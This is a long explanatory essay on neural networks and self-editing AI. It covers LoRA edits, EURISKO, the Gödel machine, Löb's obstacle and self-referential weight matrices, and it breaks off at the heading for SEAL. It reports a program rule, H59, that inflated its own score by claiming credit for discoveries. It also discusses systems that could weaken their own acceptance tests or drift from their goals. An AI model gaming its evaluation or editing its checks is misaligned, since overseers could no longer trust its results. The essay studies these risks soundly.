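# Neural networks as a route to AI systems that edit themselves

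## What self-editing means and what there is to edit

A self-editing AI system makes lasting changes to itself. It may change the numbers inside its neural network, the program around that network, or the process that trains its next version. Most AI systems do none of this. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) notes that developers normally train a language model once and then freeze it. Every user then gets answers from the same numbers until a new model comes out.

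The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing raised it in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004). He imagined a machine whose starting instructions could, for good reason, modify themselves. After a while they might have changed beyond recognition, yet the machine might still be getting the results its builders wanted, and much more efficiently. Turing's goal was a machine that learns from experience. He said that letting it alter its own instructions supplies a mechanism, "but this of course does not get us very far".

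I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, made the idea famous with an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument assumes a machine that already beats every human designer, so it leaves open whether anything weaker could start the process. Good also guessed that the first such machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but for decades most attempts at self-editing used ordinary code.

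### A rule and a neuron

Take a program that blocks unwanted email. In a hand-written system, a person puts the behaviour into code:

`if links >= 2 and sender_unknown: block`

Anyone who reads the line knows what the program will do. A programmer can make it more lenient by changing the 2 to a 5, which changes nothing else about the program. Larger hand-written systems can be read and edited in the same way. *The Essential Turing* describes the expert systems used for tasks such as medical diagnosis. Their builders interview specialists and turn the answers into a long list of if-then statements. EURISKO, an early program that rewrote its own rules of thumb, worked on similar material.

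A learned system stores the behaviour as numbers. The smallest example is a single artificial neuron with two inputs: the number of links in the email, and a 1 if the sender is unknown or a 0 if not. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁ × links + w₂ × unknown

Suppose the program blocks any email that scores above 0.7, and its weights start at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = −0.1. A stranger's email with two links scores 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, so it gets through. If a person then marks it as spam, its score should have been 1.

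Gradient descent is the standard method for correcting the weights. It needs a measure of error, here half the squared difference between the score and the target: ½ × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125. For each weight it then works out the slope, meaning how fast the error changes as that weight changes. For this neuron the slope is (score − target) × input, which gives −0.5 × 2 = −1 for w₁ and −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 for w₂. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the error. The method moves each weight against its slope by a small fraction, the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1:

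- w₁ goes from 0.3 to 0.4
- w₂ goes from −0.1 to −0.05

The same email now scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.05 = 0.75, and the program blocks it. The arithmetic gave each weight's contribution to the error, so nobody had to work out which part of the program was at fault.

But the step also raises the score of a two-link email from a friend from 0.6 to 0.8, so the program now blocks that too. Training deals with this by going over many examples repeatedly. If it alternates between these two emails, with a target of 1 for the stranger's and 0 for the friend's, the weights settle at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Both emails then get the right score, but the neuron now ignores links and blocks every email from a stranger. Nobody chose this rule. It emerged because two examples were too few to exclude it.

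A language model does the same thing at a much larger scale. Its weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. Each row works much like the neuron above, and the outputs of one layer of rows become the inputs of the next. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Gradient descent finds a slope for each one, but no line among them corresponds to "block if the sender is unknown".

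### Fine-tuning and low-rank edits

Fine-tuning continues this process on a trained model. The developer collects new examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and runs more gradient steps from the existing weights. If W is one of the original weight matrices, the result is W plus some change. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model, so each specialised version takes up as much storage as the original.

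Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much smaller edit. They left W frozen and wrote the new matrix as

W' = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. The width they share is the rank, r. With r = 1, A is a single row of numbers that measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input, and B is a single column that sets what the layer adds to its output in proportion. A rank of 8 allows eight such pairs. This is what makes the edit "low-rank": it can push the layer's output in only a few directions, however large the matrix is.

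The saving is easy to count. A matrix with d rows and k columns has d × k weights, while B and A together have r × (d + k). *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix dimension and 8 as a rank. For a square matrix of that size:

- full change: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- low-rank change: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers

That is 256 times fewer, and Hu and colleagues reduced the number further on GPT-3 by editing only some of its matrices. They trained 4.7 million numbers instead of 175 billion and got 73.4% on a test of turning questions into database queries. Full fine-tuning got 73.8%, a difference within the variation between runs. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the small edit did better, with 91.7% against 89.5%. Even a rank of 1 was often enough. They did not expect such small edits to work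 everywhere, since a model that had to work in a language missing from its original training would probably need a much larger change.

A system that edits itself can also try a low-rank edit and then undo it. Once BA is trained, the system can add it to W, so the edited model runs exactly as fast as before, and subtracting BA restores the original.

A useful edit can be very small. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Training on worked examples needed edits 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Probably the model already had most of the skill and the edit brought it out. Finding the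 13 numbers still took a full training procedure, so a person could not simply have typed them in.

### The parts that can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model's weights plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The scaffold determines what text the model receives and what happens to the text it produces. The process that made the weights adds three more places to intervene.

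| Part | What it is | Example of an edit | When behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers in the network | Add BA to one matrix | At the next answer |
| Scaffold | Prompts, stored memory, tools, control code | Give the model a tool for running tests | At the next run |
| Training data | The examples or problems used in training | Write new practice questions | After more training |
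| Training code | The error measure or reward, the learning rate, the update rule | Reward shorter solutions | After more training |
| Architecture | The number, size and wiring of the layers | Add layers | Usually after substantial retraining |

Most existing methods change a model's weights indirectly. *Self-WSP* (2026) lists several: some models train on explanations, data or rewards they generated, others rewrite the code that calls them, and others learn to write their own fine-tuning examples. In weight-space programming, by contrast, a language model reads a network's weights and decides their new values by reasoning, without gradient descent.

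Some things that look like self-editing leave no lasting change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that alter a model's state from methods that use more computation on an answer, for instance by trying twenty solutions and keeping the most common one. The second kind can raise accuracy considerably but leaves the model unchanged. Whatever a chatbot picks up within one conversation and loses when it ends also leaves no lasting change. A notes file that an agent keeps and consults for months is less clear-cut. Ren and colleagues count stored memory as part of the scaffold, so rewriting the file is a modest form of self-editing.

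### The loop

Six steps turn the ability to change into a process:

1. **Read.** The system gets access to its own weights, code or training records, and to evidence of where it fails.
2. **Propose.** An editor, either the system itself or another program, suggests a change.
3. **Apply.** The change goes into a copy, directly or through a training run.
4. **Test.** An acceptance test compares the copy with the current version.
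5. **Adopt.** If the copy passes, it becomes the successor and takes over.
6. **Repeat.** The successor, not the original, proposes the next change.

Ordinary training does only part of what self-editing requires. Engineers look for failures and choose the data, gradient descent computes and applies the changes, and engineers test the result and decide whether to release it. These changes don't improve the editing procedure itself, since gradient descent works the same way after a million updates as it did at the start.

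Language models can take over some of the engineers' share of the work. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the language model Kimi K2 wrote ten candidate reward functions at a time, which is an edit to training code. A short training run with each candidate then made a low-rank edit to a separate, 3-billion-parameter model, and the candidates were ranked by that model's score on 1,319 mathematics questions. The procedure proposes, applies and tests edits without a person in between, but it is not self-editing because Kimi K2 never changes. The ranking also shows how easily step 4 goes wrong. Some candidates score well by luck, so the questions used to pick a winner don't give a fair measure of how good it is. A sound measurement needs a held-out test, with questions that played no part in proposing or choosing the change.

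### Editing, improving, and improving at improving

A system can edit itself without getting any better. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to evade detection software but keep the same behaviour. Self-improvement requires the successor to be better at something. A claim of self-improvement means little unless it specifies the skill, because a gain in one skill can come with a loss in another.

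In recursive self-improvement, the change must also make the system better at producing the next change. Good drew this distinction before the 1965 paper, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Good defined learning as modifying a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to improve, and "learning of type II" as doing the same to the method of modification. The email neuron learns only in the first sense, because its weights change but the rule for changing them does not.

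In a language model, the editor is harder to separate from the system being edited, because the same weights may both answer questions and propose the edits. Any edit to those weights then also changes the editor, for better or worse. To show recursion, an experimenter would have to give the original and its successor the same editing job and find that the successor does it better. A rising score over several rounds is not enough, because an editor that never improves can also find several good edits in a row.

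Recursion also doesn't guarantee runaway growth. Suppose the first edit adds 10 points to some score and each later edit adds half as much as the one before. Every edit helps, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each edit instead adds 10% more than the last, the gains keep growing until something outside the loop, such as computing power, limits them. Gains tend to grow as the system becomes a better editor, but they also tend to shrink because the easy repairs are made first. Yampolskiy illustrates the shrinking with a program that speeds up other programs. Applied to itself, it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and soon nothing.

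A fully self-editing system can change every part in the table above, and can choose, test and adopt the changes without human help. This definition doesn't cover speed, so a fully self-editing system might improve more slowly than one whose changes still need human approval. It is an open question whether any system should be able to change all of its parts. Yampolskiy asks whether some portions, such as the encoded goals or the module that verifies changes, must stay the same from one generation to the next. One reason to keep the verification module unchanged is that a system that can edit its acceptance test can pass by making the test easier.

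### Two questions about ease

Neural networks made it easier to change a program in small steps. Every weight is a number that can move a little without breaking the program, and gradient descent supplies a direction for all of them at once. By contrast, if you delete one character from the email rule, it may not run at all. But the programmer who changed the 2 to a 5 knew what would follow, while the gradient step that caught the stranger's email also blocked the friend's. Making changes easier does not by itself show which changes are worth making or what else they will disturb.

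The question of whether neural networks have opened a route to self-editing AI has two parts. The first is whether a learned system is easier to change than a hand-written one. The second is whether a learned system can more easily make good changes to itself.

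## Hand-written programs built to rewrite themselves: EURISKO and the Gödel machine

EURISKO and the Gödel machine show how far a hand-written program could go in editing itself. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began EURISKO in 1976. It tried out changes to its own rules and kept the ones that seemed to work. It ran for thousands of hours and won two tournaments, but it kept breaking in odd ways. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It changes its code only after proving that the change will be an improvement. There is a theorem about the quality of its edits, but nobody has yet got a Gödel machine to do useful work.

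### AM and its short programs

EURISKO grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for a doctoral thesis at Stanford. AM started with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. Lenat (1977) reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in one hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

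Lenat wrote AM in Lisp, a programming language in which programs have the same form as the data they handle, so one program can easily take another apart. Each concept had a definition in the form of a short Lisp test. The test for a set of sets amounts to:

`X is a set, and every element of X is a set`

AM could generalise the concept by replacing "set" with "list" throughout. It then treated the new test as a definition, searched for examples, and kept the new concept if the examples looked interesting.

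In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) retraced how such steps led AM from sets to number theory. AM loosened a test for identical lists into a test for lists of the same size. A heuristic called CANONIZE then replaced every element of a list with the same token, T, so that any two lists of the same size became identical. A list of three Ts behaves much like the number 3, and Lenat named the new concept "Numbers". AM later found that some factorisations were pairs and made these a separate concept, which led it to the primes. When it restricted addition to primes, the sums it found were the even numbers. It proposed that every even number is a sum of primes, a version of Goldbach's conjecture.

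After that, AM gradually stopped making useful discoveries. Its definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, and small edits to half a page of code rarely produced anything useful. Haase found a second cause in CANONIZE, which recognised only a few simple ways of grouping lists and couldn't work on the kind of concept it had just produced. It fired only once, to produce the concept of number. AM also had no way to write new heuristics, so it could edit its mathematics but not the rules Lenat had given it for doing mathematics.

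### Rules that edit rules

Lenat's remedy was to treat heuristics as another kind of concept, so that any heuristic that modified concepts could also modify heuristics, including itself. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that the early attempts went badly. Each heuristic consisted of an IF part and a THEN part, many of them over a page long, and editing these nearly always produced useless rules.

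Over six years Lenat divided the two parts into dozens of small labelled compartments, called slots. A heuristic might have these, among others:

- **If-Potentially-Relevant:** a quick test of whether the rule might apply
- **If-Truly-Relevant:** a slower and more careful test
- **Then-Conjecture:** a statement to propose
- **Then-Define-New-Concepts:** concepts to create
- **Worth:** a score from 0 to 1,000 for how useful the rule has been

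The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce rules that worked. The labels also helped. Code in the slot for defining new concepts had a predictable format and running time, so edits could conform to both. EURISKO also added about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

Lenat describes one edit in enough detail to follow:

1. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded. A second heuristic recommended generalising any operation with a good record, so EURISKO put that job on its list of tasks.
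2. A third heuristic found that H12's quick test joined its conditions with AND. It made a copy, H12′, with OR in place of AND, so that any one condition was now enough.
3. EURISKO tried H12′. The quick test passed much more often, but the careful test passed no more often than before, and the quick test was hardly any faster. The edit had gained nothing.
4. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in an If slot. Another said never to generalise the quick test of a heuristic, and a third said never to change the main connective in any slot.
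5. Most of these rules were too sweeping. EURISKO therefore gave each only some chance of being followed and kept records of how it did. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

One bad edit led EURISKO to acquire two rules about how to edit, which is recursion on a small scale. However, Lenat gave no comparison of its edits before and after it acquired them.

### The fleet tournaments

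EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game with well over a hundred pages of rules. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. A fleet can have up to 100 distinct ships, each with about 50 design choices, so nobody could check every possible fleet. Lenat added 146 concepts about the game by hand and gave EURISKO a conventional fleet of twenty large ships to start from.

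EURISKO made variants, simulated battles between them and looked for differences between winner and loser. From each difference it proposed several rules, which it checked against past battles, running new ones when those weren't enough. The first variants were random, but later ones followed rules it had learned, such as building more, smaller ships with more armour.

The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and the enemy with 15, and after five exchanges the enemy had none. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, but a new EURISKO design won again in 1982. Many of the specific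 designs no longer worked, but general design principles carried over, such as preferring choices just short of the extreme.

Lenat acknowledged that these were loopholes in the game and had little to do with naval strategy. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit still left enough crew, at 100.

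EURISKO spent 1,300 hours of computer time on the fleets, and about every 12 hours Lenat went through the results, deleted rules that looked wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with about 40%. Schmidhuber argued in 1987 that programs like this depended on the user to judge their output and weed out bad rules. Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, repeat this criticism in a survey. The 60/40 split fits that criticism, but it also means that EURISKO contributed more than a random generator would have, and Lenat credited EURISKO with all the innovative designs.

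EURISKO's results in other domains were mixed. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 as interesting, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics and 7 were useful new kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was powerful for set theory or number theory. In chip design, it found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once, which Lenat's team then used as a building block.

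### The rule that took credit

EURISKO could also edit some of its own machinery. Its main loop and about half of its Lisp functions were represented as editable concepts. Lisp has a fast test for whether two things are the same object, EQ, and a slower one for whether they have the same contents, EQUAL. EURISKO inferred from examples that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and replaced one with the other in its own code. Most of these edits were useless or introduced bugs, though a few helped. Lenat also made the code that controlled the main loop editable so that the program could improve it, but the result was "always" bugs.

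The most instructive failure involved H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote. Its Worth soon rose almost to the maximum of 999, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. Whenever another heuristic made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO raised the Worth of heuristics credited with discoveries, so H59's Worth rose even though it hadn't discovered anything.

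Such a rule was hard to block because the heuristics could edit any safeguard Lenat put into the code. The scoring system had failed without a fixed part of the kind Yampolskiy asks about, so Lenat ended up with a small protected core that the rest of the program could not modify.

A second oddity was a heuristic EURISKO produced that classed all machine-written heuristics as terrible and marked them for deletion. This heuristic was among the first EURISKO deleted, so the problem corrected itself.

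### Why the edits worked, and the dispute about it

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown traced AM's success to the way it represented its concepts. Lisp descends from mathematical logic, and many mathematical ideas have short definitions in it, so a small change to one of these definitions often produces another meaningful one. They also conceded that any program that generates enough short Lisp tests will produce some that a mathematician recognises. On this account, AM owed much of its success to a lucky match between Lisp and mathematics.

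Heuristics had no such match with Lisp, and Lenat tried to build one with the slots. This explanation fits the rest of the record fairly well, since edits worked on short definitions and three-line slots but failed on long definitions, page-long rules and control code. How easily a hand-written system can be edited therefore depends on how people have written it. Lenat needed years to find a good format for heuristics, and new subjects kept requiring new slots.

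But most of the evidence comes from Lenat, who built the program. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of how research based on large, impressive programs often has unclear theoretical content. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance. Some of the published rules relied on undefined terms such as "structurally similar", and one rule raised the priority of anything the user had just mentioned. This made it hard to tell how much of the discovery came from the heuristics and how much from undescribed code or from Lenat himself. Lenat accepted many of their detailed points, including that the 243 rules were really about 150 pieces of code, some of them very large.

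No experiment settled the question at the time. In 1987, Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a failure in method, because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it worked. Outsiders could hardly have run such studies on EURISKO. According to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, Lenat kept its source code private and later said he had no copy. White_Flame found code for both programs in 2023, and the EURISKO code ran again in 2024.

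### The Gödel machine's proof searcher

EURISKO accepted H59 because it judged changes by a score. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, replaced the score with a proof. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, such as a learning program that controls a robot. It also has a list of axioms that describe the hardware, what the machine's builders know about the environment, the goal, and the machine's own starting code. The machine can hold a full description of itself without circularity because a program can print its own text.

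The third part, the proof searcher, runs many small programs that write proofs, and each may also write a candidate replacement for the machine's code. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, a valid inference from earlier lines or a direct observation of the machine's own memory. Every finished proof is therefore valid without a separate check.

The searcher is looking for one kind of theorem. Let u be the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, after subtracting the cost of computing. The theorem says that at some time t:

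u(switch to the new code at t) > u(keep the old code and go on searching at t)

Once the searcher has proved this, a checking routine confirms that t has not yet passed, and the machine then runs the new code. The new code cannot take over in any other way.

### What the optimality theorem says

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the Gödel machine makes is "globally optimal", even though the machine takes the first improvement it finds. Before it rewrites itself, the machine must prove that doing so is better than continuing to search, and continuing to search includes any rewrite it would find later.

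Suppose the old code on its own would earn 100 points. The searcher finds a rewrite that would earn 110 but would also delete the searcher. If the machine waited another hour, it would lose 1 point but find a rewrite that would earn 150, so continuing to search would earn 149. It is therefore false that switching now is better, and a machine with true axioms can't prove a false statement, so it keeps searching. When the machine does prove that switching now is better, no rewrite it might have found later could have made waiting the better choice.

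The argument is short and correct, but "optimal" has a narrow meaning here. Switching now is optimal only compared with waiting for whatever this particular searcher would find, and a much better program may exist that the searcher would never reach. The result also requires the axioms to be true, while Schmidhuber assumes only that they are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict each other. For example, a consistent set of axioms can include the false claim that pressing a lever earns 3 points when it earns nothing. The machine may then prove that it should press the lever for as long as it runs.

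Within these limits, the machine can change almost everything, including its proof searcher. *2006* (2007), a later overview of AI's history and prospects, points out that the best rewrite may even destroy the searcher. The goal is also part of the code, so a rewrite could replace it, provided that doing so serves the old goal.

| | AM | EURISKO | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the task | Could edit | Could edit | Could edit |
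| Rules for making edits | Fixed | Could edit heuristics and slots; edits to control code caused bugs | Could edit the proof searcher |
| Test for keeping an edit | Fixed | Open to edits until Lenat protected a core | Could edit, but only after passing the current test |
| Out of reach | Its heuristics | The protected core | Hardware-reserved storage such as the clock, and any edit it can't prove useful |

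### Why it has not been practical

The search takes far too long. At the start, the searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs by length, giving shorter ones more. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of three instructions gets about a thousandth of the time and a program of twenty gets about one part in 10²⁰. If the program that finds the needed proof has twenty instructions and runs for only 1,000 steps, a computer running a billion steps a second would need roughly 3 million years to finish running it.

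Schmidhuber calls this searcher optimal in terms of growth rate, which ignores constant factors, and here the constant factor is 10²⁰. The machine may later speed up its searcher, but it has to find the first proof with the slow one. Its builders could give it a better searcher at the start, though that moves some of the work back to people.

Most useful changes are also hard to prove useful. Schmidhuber gives two easy cases. In one, the machine wastes time on a long set-up phase when it could be pressing a lever that gives reward. In the other, it doubles the speed of a subroutine, which clearly saves more time than the change takes. A harder case is EURISKO's preference for small ships, which it learned from simulated battles. To justify that preference, a Gödel machine would need axioms that let it turn such results into a proof about expected reward. This is possible in principle, because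 its axioms may include probability theory, but the proof would still have to weigh the new code against everything that further searching might find.

Gödel's results set a further limit, since any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove a change useful, people can't do much about it either. This seems to overlook that engineers adopt changes every day because tests went well, including many that a Gödel machine must pass up for lack of a proof.

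### Trusting a successor that uses the same proofs

A machine that relies on proofs has particular trouble approving successors that also rely on proofs. It can't predict everything a smarter successor will do, only that the successor will act when it has proved that the action is good. To approve the successor, the machine needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor's axioms prove is true.

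A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Write A for the axioms and P for any statement:

If A proves "if A proves P, then P is true", then A proves P.

By Löb's theorem, if a set of axioms A can prove that any proof it gives of a statement P would be correct, then A can already prove P. If A could prove this about "1 = 2", it would also prove 1 = 2 and so be inconsistent. A consistent set of axioms therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are correct, even if they are.

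Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, two AI safety researchers, worked out what this means for self-editing in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A "tiling" agent is one that approves successors much like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the most direct formal model, an agent can't approve a successor with the same axioms, only one with weaker axioms. If the first agent has a set of axioms A plus an extra axiom that A's proofs are correct, it can approve a successor that uses A alone. With ten such axioms, each added on top of the last, it can approve ten generations, but each is a weaker reasoner than its parent, and the last can't approve any successor.

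Schmidhuber's theorem doesn't remove this obstacle. He notes that a proof in favour of one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites that follow from it. This is a strength of the design, but it means the machine has to use A to judge what it will later do because of proofs in A. The machine avoids the problem when the new code is simple enough to predict in full, as with the lever-pressing routine. A faster proof searcher is a harder case because its main effect is to make the machine act on more proofs.

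Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered them only a partial answer, and they did not solve the problem for uncertain environments. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that careless fixes cause a different failure. An agent that trusts its future self too easily can put off an important task forever, because at every moment it can prove that a later version will do it.

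Limiting the length of proofs doesn't by itself solve the problem, because Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Real machines run for a limited time, so they may need to trust only proofs up to some length. A set of axioms can be used to show that its own proofs up to a fixed length are sound, if necessary by checking them all, but that may take as much computation as doing the successor's work in advance.

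Scott Garrabrant and colleagues took a different approach in *Logical Induction* (2016), with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time. It comes to trust its own future probabilities, and it assigns an increasingly high probability to its axioms not producing a contradiction within any given computable number of steps. This is closer to how people trust their own reasoning, with high confidence and no proof. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern beliefs in the long run, so a machine couldn't use them to decide which rewrite to accept now.

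Other researchers have dropped the requirement that a program prove an edit is useful before making it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but evaluates its edits by running tests, much as EURISKO evaluated its fleets in simulated battles.

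## Networks trained to produce their own updates: from self-referential weights to SEAL

In the early 1990s, a decade before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber designed neural networks that change their own weights. Gradient descent trains such a network in advance, and the network then makes further changes itself while it runs. SEAL, published by MIT researchers in 2025, applies the idea to language models less directly. The model writes its own training material, and gradient descent updates the model's weights using that material.

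### Fast weights

*Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) uses two networks so that weights can change during use. The first network reads the inputs one at a time and outputs changes to the weights of the second. Only training changes the first network's "slow" weights, while the second network's "fast" weights can change at every input, so they can store information from earlier inputs that the system will need later.

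The slow weights still can't change while the system runs. A third network could reprogram the first, but then the third would have fixed weights, and adding a fourth would only move the problem again. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, avoided this regress with a single network that can read and change all its own weights:

- **Seeing errors.** Special inputs tell the network how far its last output was from the target.
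- **Reading weights.** Every weight has an address made of 0s and 1s. A network with 1,000 weights needs ten outputs to spell out any address, since ten binary digits allow 1,024 combinations. When the network outputs an address, another special input gives it the current value of that weight.
- **Changing weights.** Ten more outputs spell the address of a weight to change, and one further output gives the amount to add.

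Some of the weights with addresses control these very outputs, so the network can also change how it makes changes.

The network has to learn how to change its own weights usefully. Training runs it on a sequence of inputs, adds up the errors, and uses gradient descent to adjust the starting weights to reduce the total. If changing its own weights during the sequence reduces the errors, training will favour starting weights that produce those changes. The number of operations per time step grows roughly with n² × log n, where n is the number of weights. A network with a million weights, which is tiny by modern standards, would need about 20 trillion operations per step. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, Schmidhuber called the design a thought experiment and did not test it.

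Schmidhuber also acknowledged that part of the system had to stay fixed: "There is no way of making everything adaptive." The network can't change the rule that better-scoring weights win. The training procedure also discards the weights the network ends up with after each sequence. It improves only the starting weights, so the next sequence begins without any of the changes the network made to itself. Schmidhuber suggested comparing the final weights with the best set so far and keeping whichever performed better. This would add the missing step of adopting the network's own changes, although the choice would only be as reliable as the test used to make it. According to Ren and colleagues, Schmidhuber developed a related safeguard over the next few years, called the success-story algorithm, which undoes self-modifications that long-term reward has not justified.

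### The modern update rule

*A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag, Schmidhuber et al., 2022) made the idea practical by changing a whole matrix at once. Its update rule comes from recent fast-weight networks, which are mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of the Transformer, the design behind current language models.

Call the matrix W. Multiplying it by the current input gives a long list of numbers, which the system splits into four parts:

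- **y**, the layer's ordinary output
- **k**, the key, a pattern whose response is about to change
- **q**, the query, a second pattern that supplies the new response
- **β**, which sets the size of the change

The matrix then changes by this rule:

W_new = W + σ(β) × (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The term v̄ is W × φ(k), the matrix's current output for the key, and v is W × φ(q), its output for the query. Their difference is the correction to make. The function σ converts β into a step size between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊗ is the outer product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other to produce a table.

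The result is a rank-1 edit, like the product BA in LoRA when B has a single column and A a single row. LoRA finds that column and row by gradient descent, whereas here the network computes them directly from its input.

For an example, take a layer with two inputs. Two rows of W produce the key, and they form a 2-by-2 block with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). Suppose that the input, after φ, is (0.5, 0.5). The key is then (1, 1), and φ turns it into (0.5, 0.5). Suppose also that other rows of W produce a query that φ turns into (0.75, 0.25), and a step size of 0.6. The block then changes as follows:

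1. Its present response to the key is (2 × 0.5, 2 × 0.5) = (1, 1).
2. Its response to the query is (2 × 0.75, 2 × 0.25) = (1.5, 0.5).
3. The difference is (0.5, −0.5), which the step size reduces to (0.3, −0.3).
4. The outer product with (0.5, 0.5) gives a table with rows (0.15, 0.15) and (−0.15, −0.15).
5. Adding this table gives a new block with rows (2.15, 0.15) and (−0.15, 1.85).

If the network receives the same input again, the key is now (1.15, 0.85), which φ turns into about (0.57, 0.43), so the next update will affect a slightly different pattern from the first. The rows that produce the query and the step size change by the same rule, so every part of the update procedure can shift as the network runs.

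### What the self-referential matrix achieved

Irie and colleagues first tested the matrix on classifying images from very few examples. The network saw labelled images from five new classes and then had to classify another image. On a set of photographs, it got 47.0% right after one example per class and 61.4% after five. DeltaNet, a similar network that keeps slow and fast weights separate, got 47.0% and 62.7%. Being able to change its own update procedure did not help the network on this task.

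The matrix did better when the task changed partway through. A stream of handwritten characters switched without warning to photographs, and the self-referential network got 53.3% of the photographs right, against 50.4% for DeltaNet. In a third experiment, one network of about a million weights learned six simple video games. On levels it hadn't seen, it reached a normalised score of 20.0, compared with 18.6 for DeltaNet and 15.3 for a version that couldn't modify itself. The lead over DeltaNet is smaller than the spread of the results, but the lead over the version without self-modification is fairly clear.

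The changes also had to last a while to be useful. In the main game experiment, the network kept them until the end of each game. When Irie and colleagues trained a version that lost its changes every 50 steps, the score fell to 16.1, about the same as with no self-modification.

Even in the main version, the matrix returned to its starting values before the next game. These networks can therefore edit themselves, but their edits do not last. Gradient descent sets only the starting weights, but those weights determine how all the later changes begin, and people choose the error that gradient descent reduces. Irie and colleagues also warned that a network that keeps changing itself might stop pursuing the objective it was trained for.

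Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to do without the outer training. Their method lets a network modify itself and gives more computing time to the versions that perform better. The network learned simple control tasks and bandit problems, in which a player must find the best of several gambles with unknown payoffs. People still supplied the performance score and the rule for allocating computing time. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) kept the outer training and put self-referential matrices into a Transformer to teach it a procedure for learning one task after another.

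Other researchers train a model while it is in use but keep gradient descent as the update rule. Dynamic evaluation updates a language model with a gradient step after each prediction, using the word that actually came next. Test-time training temporarily fine-tunes a model on the few examples that come with a problem. In both methods, people decide what the model trains on and how, whereas SEAL leaves some of those decisions to the model.

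### SEAL's two loops

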